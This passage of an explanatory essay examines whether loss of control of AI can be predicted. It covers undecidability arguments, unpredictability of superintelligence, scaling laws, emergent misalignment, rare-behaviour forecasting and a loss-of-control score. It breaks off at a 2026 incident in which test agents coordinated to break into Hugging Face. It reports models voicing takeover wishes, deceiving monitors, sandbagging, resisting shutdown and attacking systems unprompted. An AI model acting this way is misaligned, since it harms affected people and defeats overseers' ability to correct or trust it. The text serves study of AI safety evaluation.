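3. If D outputs "virus", CV infects nothing. If D outputs "not a virus", CV infects another program.
4. In the first case CV is harmless, so D was wrong. In the second case CV is a virus, so D was wrong again.
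5. D is therefore not perfect, which contradicts the first step.

The proof shows that every detector misjudges some program, but not that any single virus escapes every detector. If D wrongly clears CV, a cruder detector could still catch CV by flagging every program that contains a copy of D, although another program would fool that detector. Cohen likewise concluded that any particular virus can be detected, although every detection scheme can be evaded by some virus. He expected viruses and defences to coexist and evolve, with no final winner.

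Cohen also noticed that his definition of a virus covers some legitimate programs. A compiler translates human-written code into a form that computers can run, and some compilers produce new versions of themselves, which makes them viruses by his definition. To judge a program by what it does, somebody must therefore also work out which behaviour is acceptable. This is much harder for a word like "harm" than for "virus".

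### From viruses to superintelligence

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply this kind of argument to a procedure that would decide whether a program will harm humans. Where Cohen's program consults the detector and defies it, theirs goes through the halting problem:

```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run program T on input I
    harm humans
```

T runs in isolation, so it can't hurt anyone by itself. HaltHarm therefore harms people exactly when T finishes. If a procedure could always determine whether a program will harm people, it could be applied to HaltHarm to determine whether T finishes. No procedure can do that for every T, so no procedure can always determine whether a program will harm people.

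The argument so far applies Rice's theorem to the property of causing harm. Alfonseca and colleagues extend it to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine could run any program that any computer can run, and that its input, the state of the world, could include any such program. Determining whether this one machine would cause harm then includes determining the same for every program.

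Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when it would harm people and allows it to act otherwise. Their result depends on the second condition, because a strategy that never lets the machine act would prevent all the harm without requiring any prediction, though it would also make the machine useless. The theorem shows that no procedure could be sure of blocking every harmful action while allowing every harmless one. Despite the paper's title, it doesn't show that people couldn't contain a superintelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate tests remain possible, and that in the best case the error rate could be arbitrarily small but not zero.

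They also concede that we already live with this kind of uncertainty, since people open phone apps all day even though nobody has a formal proof that doing so won't set off a chain of events that launches nuclear missiles. They doubt that we could be as relaxed about a superintelligence. That doubt is reasonable because a superintelligence might be powerful and have bad goals, but the theorem doesn't justify it, since the theorem applies equally to the phone.

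### Particular programs and verifiable designs

Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge gave the most direct reply in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). They point out that Rice's theorem is about a method that works for arbitrary programs, whereas engineers want to know about particular ones. No method can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but we can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Likewise, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict.

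The busy beaver problem shows that a problem can be undecidable in general and still be solved in particular cases. The problem is to find the longest time that an extremely simple idealised computer, with a given number of internal states, can run from a blank start before it stops. Alfonseca and colleagues used it to convey how hard containment would be, and mentioned about 40 five-state machines whose behaviour nobody had settled. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues have since settled the five-state case in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025). They enumerated 181,385,789 machines, determined whether each one stops, and verified the result with Coq, a program that checks proofs. The longest run that ends takes 47,176,870 steps.

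This should not make anyone too optimistic about AI, because a particular program can be too hard to understand in practice even though no theorem forbids understanding it. Adding just one state to a tiny five-state machine makes the problem enormously harder. The longest-running six-state machine that Alfonseca and colleagues knew of takes more than 10^36,534 steps to stop. CSER also grants that complex AI systems may well have unintended consequences that nobody foresees.

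Engineers can make the task easier by choosing designs they know how to check. CSER suggests building AI that does not run arbitrary programs as part of its work. Alfonseca and colleagues had already rejected this approach. They consider it fine for scheduling trains but too restrictive for a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change, though they don't prove that such work needs an unrestricted machine. CSER replies that the problems people care about are not arbitrary, and that a system that ran arbitrary programs would hardly deserve to be called superintelligent.

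Melo and colleagues propose building systems from parts with proven properties and making sure that the systems always stop. An ordinary neural network always stops, because it does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each output. In principle, it could therefore be tested on every possible input, but an input of only 300 bits has 2^300 possible values, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Putting a second program, the judge, between the network and the world would take less computation. The judge checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default.

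The judge guarantees only that every output will pass the judge's test. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty is writing a judge that captures human values. Agents add another difficulty, because an agent calls a model repeatedly until the task is done, and this loop may never end even if each step does. Limiting the number of steps ensures that the loop ends, but a judge that approves each action separately could still approve a harmful sequence.

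### Cautious tests and time limits

A test can also avoid the theorems if its only mistakes are to reject safe programs. Suppose a company refuses to run any program whose code contains an instruction to delete files. It will reject many harmless programs, including those whose delete instruction would never run. But if the check covers every way of deleting a file, no program that passes can delete one. Pérez-Acle makes the general point that a gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse, not a correct verdict on every program.

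Antivirus software is less strict and tolerates some false alarms and some missed viruses in order to catch a large number, as Cohen suggested in 1984. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, still described defence as infeasible "in large classes of systems", and he was right if defence means perfect detection. But "impossible doesn't mean hopeless", as Evans (2017) concludes in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, and a product that stops most of the viruses in circulation is well worth having.

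The comparison with AI is weaker when it comes to recovering from errors. A person whose antivirus program misses something can usually restore the machine from a backup, and the makers can update the program for everybody else. With AI, a single miss could be enough for a permanent loss of control, so an error rate that is excellent for antivirus software might be unacceptable. This argument is about how serious errors are, though, and would still apply if harm were decidable but the tests were sloppy.

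Time limits help as well. Pérez-Acle works out what finite evidence can establish about three kinds of rule, and how a fixed limit changes the answer:

| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes, by recording the action | No |
| Never let published output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Answer every request eventually | No | No |
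| Any of these, judged over a fixed number of steps | Yes | Yes, but at nearly the full cost of running the program |

The third rule is harder to check than the first because a request that has gone unanswered for a year might still be answered tomorrow. If there is a deadline, an inspector can run the program until then and see whether the answer came. But Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must, for some programs, take essentially the whole time limit. That is fine for a program that runs for a minute, but an agent that will work for a year might need something close to a year-long rehearsal, in a simulation good enough to stand in for the people and computers it will deal with.

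*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) applies a time limit to a question closer to loss of control. An agent is corrigible if it accepts correction, including being switched off. Whether an arbitrary agent will *ever* violate corrigibility is undecidable, because a method for deciding it would also solve the halting problem. But a verifier can efficiently check whether a violation will occur within a fixed number of steps, a case the paper calls a "decidable island". The resulting guarantee covers only those steps, so someone has to repeat the check for as long as the agent runs.

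### Does undecidability make misalignment inevitable?

Several papers from 2026 draw much stronger conclusions. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) say in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* that they have used the halting problem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem to prove that misalignment is inevitable in sufficiently general systems. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements that the axioms can neither prove nor disprove.

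Undecidability doesn't make misalignment inevitable. The halting problem is undecidable, but plenty of programs halt. Similarly, the lack of a universal test for alignment doesn't make any particular system misaligned. At most, we may be unable to confirm that a well-behaved system is well-behaved.

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues regard misalignment as unavoidable, so they recommend a mixture of AI agents with different aims that keep one another in check. To test the idea, they ran ten debates on ethical topics in which a human or certain AI models made provocative arguments, then analysed 1,029 comments. Models with openly available weights changed their opinions more often than proprietary ones. This shows how easily models shift position in a discussion, but offers little evidence about whether a varied group of agents would stop one of its members from escaping control.

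In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes a more careful case, partly against Melo and colleagues. He accepts that a checker can, in principle, verify any one fixed, finite system, but points out that finite problems can still be infeasible to solve in practice. Chess has a finite number of positions, so a method for playing it perfectly exists, but there are roughly 10^44 of them, too many for any computer to work through. Melo and colleagues had conceded something similar about their own proposal.

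Gumbau Mezquita's more original point concerns systems that rewrite themselves, since a safety certificate for one version doesn't automatically cover the next. He proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every system whether the next modification will preserve its safety. He adds that using a second AI as a supervisor doesn't help, because a supervisor able to audit a fully general system would also be fully general and need auditing itself.

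From this he concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. The theorem doesn't establish that, because it again concerns all systems together rather than each one individually. A program could replace itself each day with a version that prints the next whole number. It would never stop changing, yet a short proof would show that every future version will only print a number. A self-modifying AI would be far harder to reason about, but the theorem doesn't establish whether developers could restrict it to changes they can verify.

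AI systems have become very good at finding proofs, and in October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated mathematical manuscripts. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) explains why this success doesn't carry over directly to verifying that programs are safe. To show that a statement has a proof (a Σ₁ claim, in logicians' notation), it is enough to produce one. But to show that a program has no exploitable flaw (a Π₁ claim), one has to cover every possible attack, which no list of failed attacks does.

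Kang and Kim then prove that a better searcher doesn't remove the limit. If an AI gives up after trying a limited number of candidates, then every undecidable problem has infinitely many cases where it gives up although an answer exists. A better searcher will find more flaws than a weaker one, but its failure to find a flaw still doesn't prove that a program is safe. Their result doesn't rule out an AI proving that a particular program has no flaws.

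*Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) proposes a useful classroom exercise in which students look for products whose claims, taken at face value, would require deciding some property of arbitrary programs. A vendor who says that its scanner recognises any unsafe AI system is making such a claim. A vendor who says that its own system can't send data outside a particular network may be wrong, but Rice's theorem gives no reason to think so.

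Pérez-Acle also measured how often the difficulty arises, using simulations with 2.2 million random programs and with others designed to contradict their checker. The obstruction was "adversarial rather than typical". This is less reassuring for a capable AI system with the goal of passing inspection, which would resemble Cohen's contradictory virus more than a random program, particularly if it could study the inspector. In that case, the danger would come from the system's goals and access, both of which people can influence, rather than from undecidability alone.

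### Predicting a better player

The second argument goes back to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who tried to write a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. His editor, John Campbell, rejected it, telling him that he couldn't write this story and "neither can anyone else". An author can't work out what a much cleverer character would do without being that clever.

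If you could predict every move that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would make, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves yourself. *Vingean uncertainty*, an essay on Vinge's idea, infers that Deep Blue's programmers had to give up the ability to foresee its exact moves to build a machine that played better than they did. They still knew that it would try to win and had good reason to expect it to succeed. As Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains, greater confidence in a program's strength makes us surer of the final result and less sure of the next move.

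The essay uses a thought experiment to separate confidence about the next move from confidence about who will win. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down how likely you think each legal move is. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with exactly those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but you should expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a good chance against RandomBlue. A strange move from Deep Blue is probably strong for a reason you missed, while the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

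In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy formalises the idea that no person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. He argues by contradiction. If a person could predict those decisions accurately, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person.

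This argument is persuasive as a claim about predicting *every* decision by unaided thought. It doesn't rule out predicting some decisions, and Yampolskiy agrees that forecasts can do better than chance. It also doesn't cover people who use machines. Anyone with a copy of a chess program and the same settings can run it to find its next move, without becoming a better player. The argument fails altogether in very simple games such as noughts and crosses, where an adult who knows the best strategy can't lose, even to a superintelligent opponent.

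Yampolskiy quotes two people who thought that Vinge had exaggerated. Bostrom suggested that the values of a superintelligence's creators would largely determine what the world would look like, so forecasters could start from those values. This assumes that the creators succeed in passing their values on, which people worried about misalignment doubt. The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that the laws of physics would still allow us to exclude some possibilities. That is true, but a great many disasters are physically possible.

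On the whole, Vinge's point helps those who worry about loss of control. Sceptics often ask for a detailed account of how an AI system could defeat human efforts to stop it, but the lack of one is weak evidence of safety. A beginner about to play a strong chess program should expect to lose, even though she can't predict the moves that will beat her.

We may not be in the beginner's position, because she knows that the program is trying to beat her, whereas the argument gives no reason to think that a superintelligent system would work against us. Nobody could predict Deep Blue's moves, for example, but it was no danger to anyone. The case for danger also needs the premises about goals and power, which Yampolskiy overlooks when he concludes that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible for ever.

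Deep Blue could only choose chess moves. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a novice can't imagine everything a top chess program might do on the board, but can be sure that it won't reach out and upset the board. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's sceptical view that people can stay safe by withholding power from AI systems. But the point becomes less reassuring with each permission people give an agent, because a system that can write code, send messages and spend money has many more possible moves than its overseers can list.

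The other reason is that Deep Blue's programmers wrote its goal, so they knew what outcome to expect. Developers of today's models have to infer a system's goal from its training and behaviour, so their forecast of the outcome can be no better than that inference.

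## Can tests on existing AI models forecast loss of control?

Developers have to infer a model's goals partly from its behaviour, and before release they see most of that behaviour in evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Nobody can check a test for loss of control against later outcomes, as a bank can check its credit scores against loans that went bad. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the event "fully observable only post hoc", when it may be too late to reverse. Researchers therefore test for precursors, such as deceiving a supervisor in a simulation or resisting shutdown.

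Precursors are useful for forecasting only if test results carry over to later models and to real use, and if the precursors lead to loss of control. Most of the evidence below is about how well results carry over, which researchers can study. Whether the precursors lead to loss of control is still mainly a matter of argument.

### Scaling laws and sudden abilities

Tests on today's models would be more informative about tomorrow's if abilities grew along a predictable curve. One quantity does. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. A scaling law describes how the loss falls as the model and its training data grow. With simplified letters, the usual form is

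L = E + A / N^a + B / D^b.

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the network), D is the amount of training data, and E is the error that would remain no matter how large N and D became. If *a* were 0.3 (a made-up value), using ten times as many parameters would halve the middle term.

Developers fit the constants on small models and extrapolate to large ones. This takes care. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters. They could see no law when they tried only four combinations of training settings at each size, but with 256 they got an accurate one, which they tested on a model of 268 million parameters. They still warn that extrapolation compounds small errors, and some current models have hundreds of billions of parameters.

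But a low loss isn't dangerous in itself. To forecast loss of control, we need to know when a model will be able to carry out a long plan or break into a computer. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. By this definition, nobody could predict an emergent ability just by extrapolating the performance of smaller models.

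Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the sudden jumps might be a mirage. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, they argued that all-or-nothing marking produces sharp jumps even when the underlying improvement is smooth. Suppose a problem has ten steps and earns a mark only if all ten are right:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
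| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

A tester who scores only final answers sees almost nothing for a long time and then a steep rise, which scoring each step could have predicted. Scoring each step helps with forecasting, but the ability itself can still rise steeply. If an agent needs to get ten steps right to copy itself to another computer, its chance of getting all ten right really does rise steeply as it gets better at each step.

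Changing how tests are marked doesn't remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that on certain tasks models improved only once their loss fell below a threshold, even with smooth marking. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, or showed too much noise or too little trend to be useful. Small changes in method also mattered. Performance on a test of common-sense questions followed a predictable trend in one research group's set-up but went up and down in another's.

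*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) concludes, more optimistically, that benchmark accuracy scales predictably with the computing power used for training. The two results may be compatible, because how well abilities can be predicted depends a lot on what stays the same between models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on research finding that models trained on the same data to the same loss tend to have the same abilities, but they add that those abilities can be hard to know in advance. When the data change, loss may not predict abilities at all. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two models that predicted text equally well but had very different abilities.

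A company that keeps its data and methods steady can probably make decent forecasts for a familiar benchmark. It is much harder for an outsider to forecast when a future model will first be able to evade its overseers, since there may be no benchmark for that ability and no earlier score above zero.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) uses an early sign inside a model during training to predict when induction heads will form. These are parts of a network that help it continue a pattern it has already seen in the text. The forecasts came with calibrated error ranges and passed a blind test whose rules were fixed beforehand. This is encouraging, but researchers already knew how to recognise induction heads, and they don't know which abilities a loss of control would require or how to recognise them.

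Training loss is becoming a less complete guide to what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, including letting a model use more computing power to answer a question. A test that allows too little computing power can therefore understate a model's abilities. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that if the score is still rising at the largest amount of computing power tested, the evaluation has measured only part of the achievable performance.

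### Narrow training with broad effects

Even a perfect forecast of what a model can do would leave out its propensities, meaning what it tends to do, and training can change these in ways that its designers don't expect. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered by accident. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on a small, specialised set of 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained security flaws. The model then began giving malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, including answers that expressed a wish to take over the world.

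The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the rate in the original study was 20% on eight questions that its researchers had picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Even 6% is far too high for a model trained only to write insecure code, and Betley and colleagues did not see the effect in models trained on secure code.

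Training a model on wrong answers can make it misbehave in unrelated areas, as training on insecure code can. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained versions of GPT-4o on wrong answers to them. They tested the models on 44 prompts. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

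Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also produced the effect by reinforcement learning, in which the model received only a score for each answer, not examples of bad answers. They suggest that a model learns many kinds of character from its training text, including nasty ones, and that rewarding one kind of bad behaviour strengthens the whole character associated with it. Checking the training data may not be enough to prevent this. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned model wrote lists of numbers, and the researchers removed any with sinister associations, such as 666. Training a second model on the remaining numbers could still make it misaligned.

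Later work makes the effect look less universal. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 openly available models, and evaluated more than a million responses. GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the 12 open models did so consistently when the training was repeated. They measured misalignment by asking models to complete neutral sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. One model wrote that the speaker would end the friendship when it had been trained on secure code, but that the speaker would hunt the person down with a gun when it had been trained on insecure code.

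Both of the consistently affected models had more than 200 billion parameters, so anyone who had tried the insecure code on small models first could have concluded that it was safe. But small models can be affected too. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that training a model with only 7 billion parameters on wrong advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from under 5% to over 40%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect sensitive to minor features of the data. Misaligned models seemed to recover after a handful of good examples, but much of the apparent recovery depended on the length of the responses.

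There is also good evidence that developers can limit the damage. Most of the affected models in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. In five of seven cases, stopping the training early avoided the broad misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill. Wang and colleagues found that training GPT-4o on a few hundred good examples largely reversed the misalignment.

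Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, go further and argue that the effect is predictable. They measured how close each of 822 prompts lay to the harmful training data in the original model's internal representation. Closer prompts tended to draw more malicious answers after training. Over 12 combinations of model and data, the average rank correlation between distance and malice was −0.73, where −1 would mean that distance ranked the prompts perfectly and 0 that it was no help. They report averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and use the best-performing layer of the network, so a forecast for a single prompt would probably be rougher. More importantly, the method predicts which prompts will draw bad answers after harmful training, but it doesn't tell a developer that an innocent-looking data set is harmful.

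A single percentage is also not enough to measure the effect. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight models and 13 sets of training data with 3,202 questions covering eight kinds of bad behaviour. Models with nearly the same overall rate could misbehave in quite different ways. This matters for loss of control because a model that has become deceptive is a more serious concern than an abusive one with the same overall score, since abuse is easy to notice.

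Ordinary tests may also detect misalignment late. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training data, their tests first showed misalignment at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. An internal feature that they associate with a "toxic persona" became noticeably more active at 5% bad data, while the tests still showed 0% misalignment. Monitoring a model's internals might therefore give earlier warning than questioning it. However, Wang and colleagues found this feature by studying models they already knew to be misaligned, and they acknowledge that searching for an unknown problem would be harder.

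None of these models was close to escaping anyone's control. They mostly gave villainous answers in a chat window, which a competent system with bad intentions would avoid. The experiments are better evidence that developers can't yet fully predict how training will change a model. Bengio and colleagues also report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test may not continue afterwards.

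### Rare behaviour and small samples

A test can also miss a behaviour simply because the behaviour is rare. Take again the agent that ignores a stop order once in 100,000 runs, and suppose that each run is independent of the others. The chance of seeing at least one lapse in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^n.

| Number of runs | Chance of at least one lapse |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 10% |
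| 100,000 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% |

Customers who run the agent a million times should expect about ten lapses, even though the agent hasn't changed since the test and the testers made no mistakes.

By the same arithmetic, an agent that lapses in an average of three runs per 1,000 has about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a lapse. A company that sees no lapses in 1,000 runs can therefore be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.3%, which would still allow up to about 3,000 lapses in a million runs. That might be tolerable for a shopping agent, but not for behaviour that could be irreversible the first time it happens.

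Real runs are also not independent. If the lapse occurs only when a customer phrases a request a certain way, it could be very common for that customer and never appear in a test without such requests.

### Forecasting from the extremes

More tests would help, but a company can't run a billion of them before each release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, introduces a way to get more information from a small sample. Engineers estimate the height of a hundred-year flood in much the same way, by studying how the highest levels in a shorter record are spread out.

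The method rests on the fact that a model's output is partly random, so a query that produces a harmless answer today might produce a harmful one on another try. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. A standard test records only whether something bad happened. Two queries can both pass it even if one has a 1 in 100 chance of going wrong and the other has a 1 in a billion chance. The forecast takes four steps:

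1. Collect a sample of queries like those the model will receive in use.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability of each one, either by asking it many times or by reading the probability of a particular bad output from the model.
3. Take the ten highest probabilities and fit a line that relates how high they are to how rare they are.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use.

The line is straight only after a transformation. For an elicitation probability *p*, Jones and colleagues use the score

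ψ = −log(−log p),

and assume that the highest score in a sample rises steadily with the logarithm of the sample size. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of unusually large observations, shows that under fairly general conditions the extremes of a sample approach one of three distributions. The steady rise belongs to one of the three, the Gumbel distribution, and Jones and colleagues assume that this is the one that applies.

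The assumption is easier to see with the probability written as 10^−k. Each time the number of queries grows tenfold, *k* shrinks by the same proportion. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong (*k* = 6), and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance (*k* = 4). These figures are invented, but they let us extend the pattern, in which *k* falls by a third each time:

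| Number of queries | k | Chance that the worst query goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

A tester who has probably seen no bad output in the first 1,000 queries can already forecast that some query in a large deployment will produce bad output fairly often.

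Jones and colleagues checked the method by treating part of a large set of queries as the test and the rest as the deployment. In one set of experiments, they forecast how likely a model was to give out dangerous information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of the forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true risk for the worst query. That is a wide margin by most standards, but it's much better than a clean test result that gives no estimate of the risk. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the probabilities instead of just the highest, did worse and underestimated the risk more often.

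Other experiments tested behavior closer to loss of control. The researchers had a model write 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model before customers use it. They then gave multiple-choice questions to a model under these instructions, to see whether any would lead it to seek power, protect itself from shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. Companies most need a forecast for questions where no system prompt in the test sample made the misaligned choice the more likely one, and on those the average error was 14 points, compared with 18 for the simpler method.

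The method assumes that queries in use come from the same mix as those in the test. That assumption may fail as soon as customers find a new use for the model or someone tries to misuse it. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, so forecasting from a thousand queries to billions would go well beyond their evidence. They also note that a model's answer to a multiple-choice question may not match what it does when left to act.

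Agents make every step harder. Estimating a small probability takes many repetitions, and an agent may need hours for each one instead of giving one short answer. The tester also has to define the bad behaviour beforehand. Extreme value theory can estimate how often a model will behave that way, but it can't identify bad behaviours the tester hasn't thought of.

### A score for loss of control

All of this concerns one ability or behaviour at a time. In November 2026, Huang and colleagues published a framework meant to combine many precursors into a single loss-of-control score. They draw on criminological theories that explain harmful acts by a combination of motive, ability and weak control, and they note that METR's Frontier Risk Report uses a similar framing of means, motive and opportunity.

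The score has three factors, which they divide into 13 aspects and measure with 29 tasks:

| Factor | Aspects | Example of a task |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned motive (M) | Curiosity, self-preservation, power-seeking, pro-AI bias, sycophancy | See whether the model changes a settled choice once that choice threatens its survival |
| Harm-enabling capability (C) | Autonomy, cyber capability, and knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Have the model fix real faults in software |
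| Monitoring evasion (E) | Situational awareness, sandbagging (hiding an ability), deception, persuasion, sabotage | See whether a monitor accepts the model's false account of what it did |

Each task gives a result between 0 and 1. Huang and colleagues average the tasks within each aspect and the aspects within each factor, then multiply:

LoC = M × C × E.

Multiplying the three scores reflects the view that all three factors have to be present. A model with scores of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4 would get 0.14. If its evasion score fell from 0.4 to 0.1, the total would drop to 0.035, even if its motives and abilities stayed the same.

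Huang and colleagues calculated the score for 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and got results from 0.06 to 0.17. Gemini 3 Pro was more prone to failure than GPT-5.2 despite having similar abilities, and the researchers attribute this to a difference in evasion. The models were generally good at recognising their circumstances, averaging 0.71 for situational awareness, but they averaged only 0.21 for sabotage. In three models where extended reasoning was optional, switching it on raised the motive scores by 18% to 33%.

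To test whether the score predicts anything, the researchers built 20 scenarios in contained environments and wrote 20 versions of each, for 400 cases in total. In one scenario, an agent that is short of computer memory could shut down another agent's program to free some. A case counts as a failure only if the agent carries out the harmful act and a monitoring model fails to catch it.

Across the 13 models, the correlation between the overall score and the average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The researchers also compared the score with the failure rate for each model in each scenario, using only the three aspects of the score relevant to that scenario. The correlation across these 260 pairs was 0.57, and it ranged from 0.51 to 0.64 within the four groups of scenarios.

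### What the score predicts

The correlation of 0.84 is high, but it comes from only 13 models. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.54 to 0.95, and this assumes the models are independent, although five belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. The correlation of 0.57 uses more data points, but they come from the same 13 models and 20 scenarios. Squaring 0.57 shows that the score accounts for only about a third of the variation in failure rates between pairs, which would still help a company decide which cases to examine first.

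Huang and colleagues also based the score and the scenarios on the same list of motives, capabilities and forms of evasion. They designed each scenario around one of each, then predicted failures from tests of the same three aspects. It is not surprising that a model that interferes with its monitor in a short test also does so in a longer one. The correlation is useful to know, but it doesn't show how often models will escape control in real use.

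Some of the scenarios push the model towards the harmful act. In one published example, the system prompt tells the agent to keep a secret copy of a malicious program before deleting the original. An agent that does so is obeying a bad instruction, which is closer to misuse than to a system pursuing its own goals. The failure rate therefore combines obedience to harmful instructions with the independent misconduct that "loss of control" suggests.

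GPT-4.1 acts as both the monitor and the judge of whether the harmful act took place. As judge, it is told what to look for and can investigate the environment, so it should catch more than it does as monitor. But if it misses the same deception in both roles, it will record that no harmful act occurred. The model that is best at deceiving could then appear safer than it is.

Some of the component tests are also debatable. One of the two curiosity tasks measures how often a model asks a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous. Most users would welcome such questions, but asking them more often raises the model's score for misaligned motive. Averaging can also hide a danger. A model that scored 1 for sabotage and 0 for the other four forms of evasion would score only 0.2 for the factor, although the ability to disable its monitor might be enough for it to evade control.

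A good correlation also does not show that multiplying the factors is right. If each factor is related to the failure rate, their simple average would probably correlate with it too. People might lose control of a factory that runs entirely on software nobody understands, without any misaligned motive, and the product would then be zero even though control was lost. The score also does not account for opportunity, so the same model gets the same overall score whether it is answering homework questions or managing a power station.

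The best evidence for the framework comes from an experiment in which researchers took Qwen3.5-27B, which failed in 32% of cases, and trained it on the motives where it had scored badly. Its failure rate fell to 25%, with little loss of general ability. The rate fell to 22% when they also told the monitor which kinds of evasion the model was best at. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers intervened on what the score had identified and failures became less common. But they tried this on only one model, which still failed in more than a fifth of cases.

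The score doesn't give a probability of losing control. Huang and colleagues describe current scores as below the level that might enable loss of control, but no one knows where that level is. A model with about 0.55 on each factor would score 0.17, and the data don't show whether real danger begins at 0.2, at 0.6 or nowhere on the scale. To find out, researchers would need a record of models that had escaped control and models that hadn't.

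Short of that, they could publish test scores for several models before release and then count how often each one causes trouble in real use. The forecast could then be checked against real incidents, such as the break-ins of July 2026, instead of simulated failures.

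## What happened in the AI agent incidents of 2026, and had they been foreseen?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Nobody had asked them to attack a real company. We can compare earlier predictions with this event because it really happened, unlike the simulated failures that researchers use to check their tests.

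The two fullest accounts appeared on 26 August. One is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which accompanied a longer technical report. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research.

### From a note to a break-in

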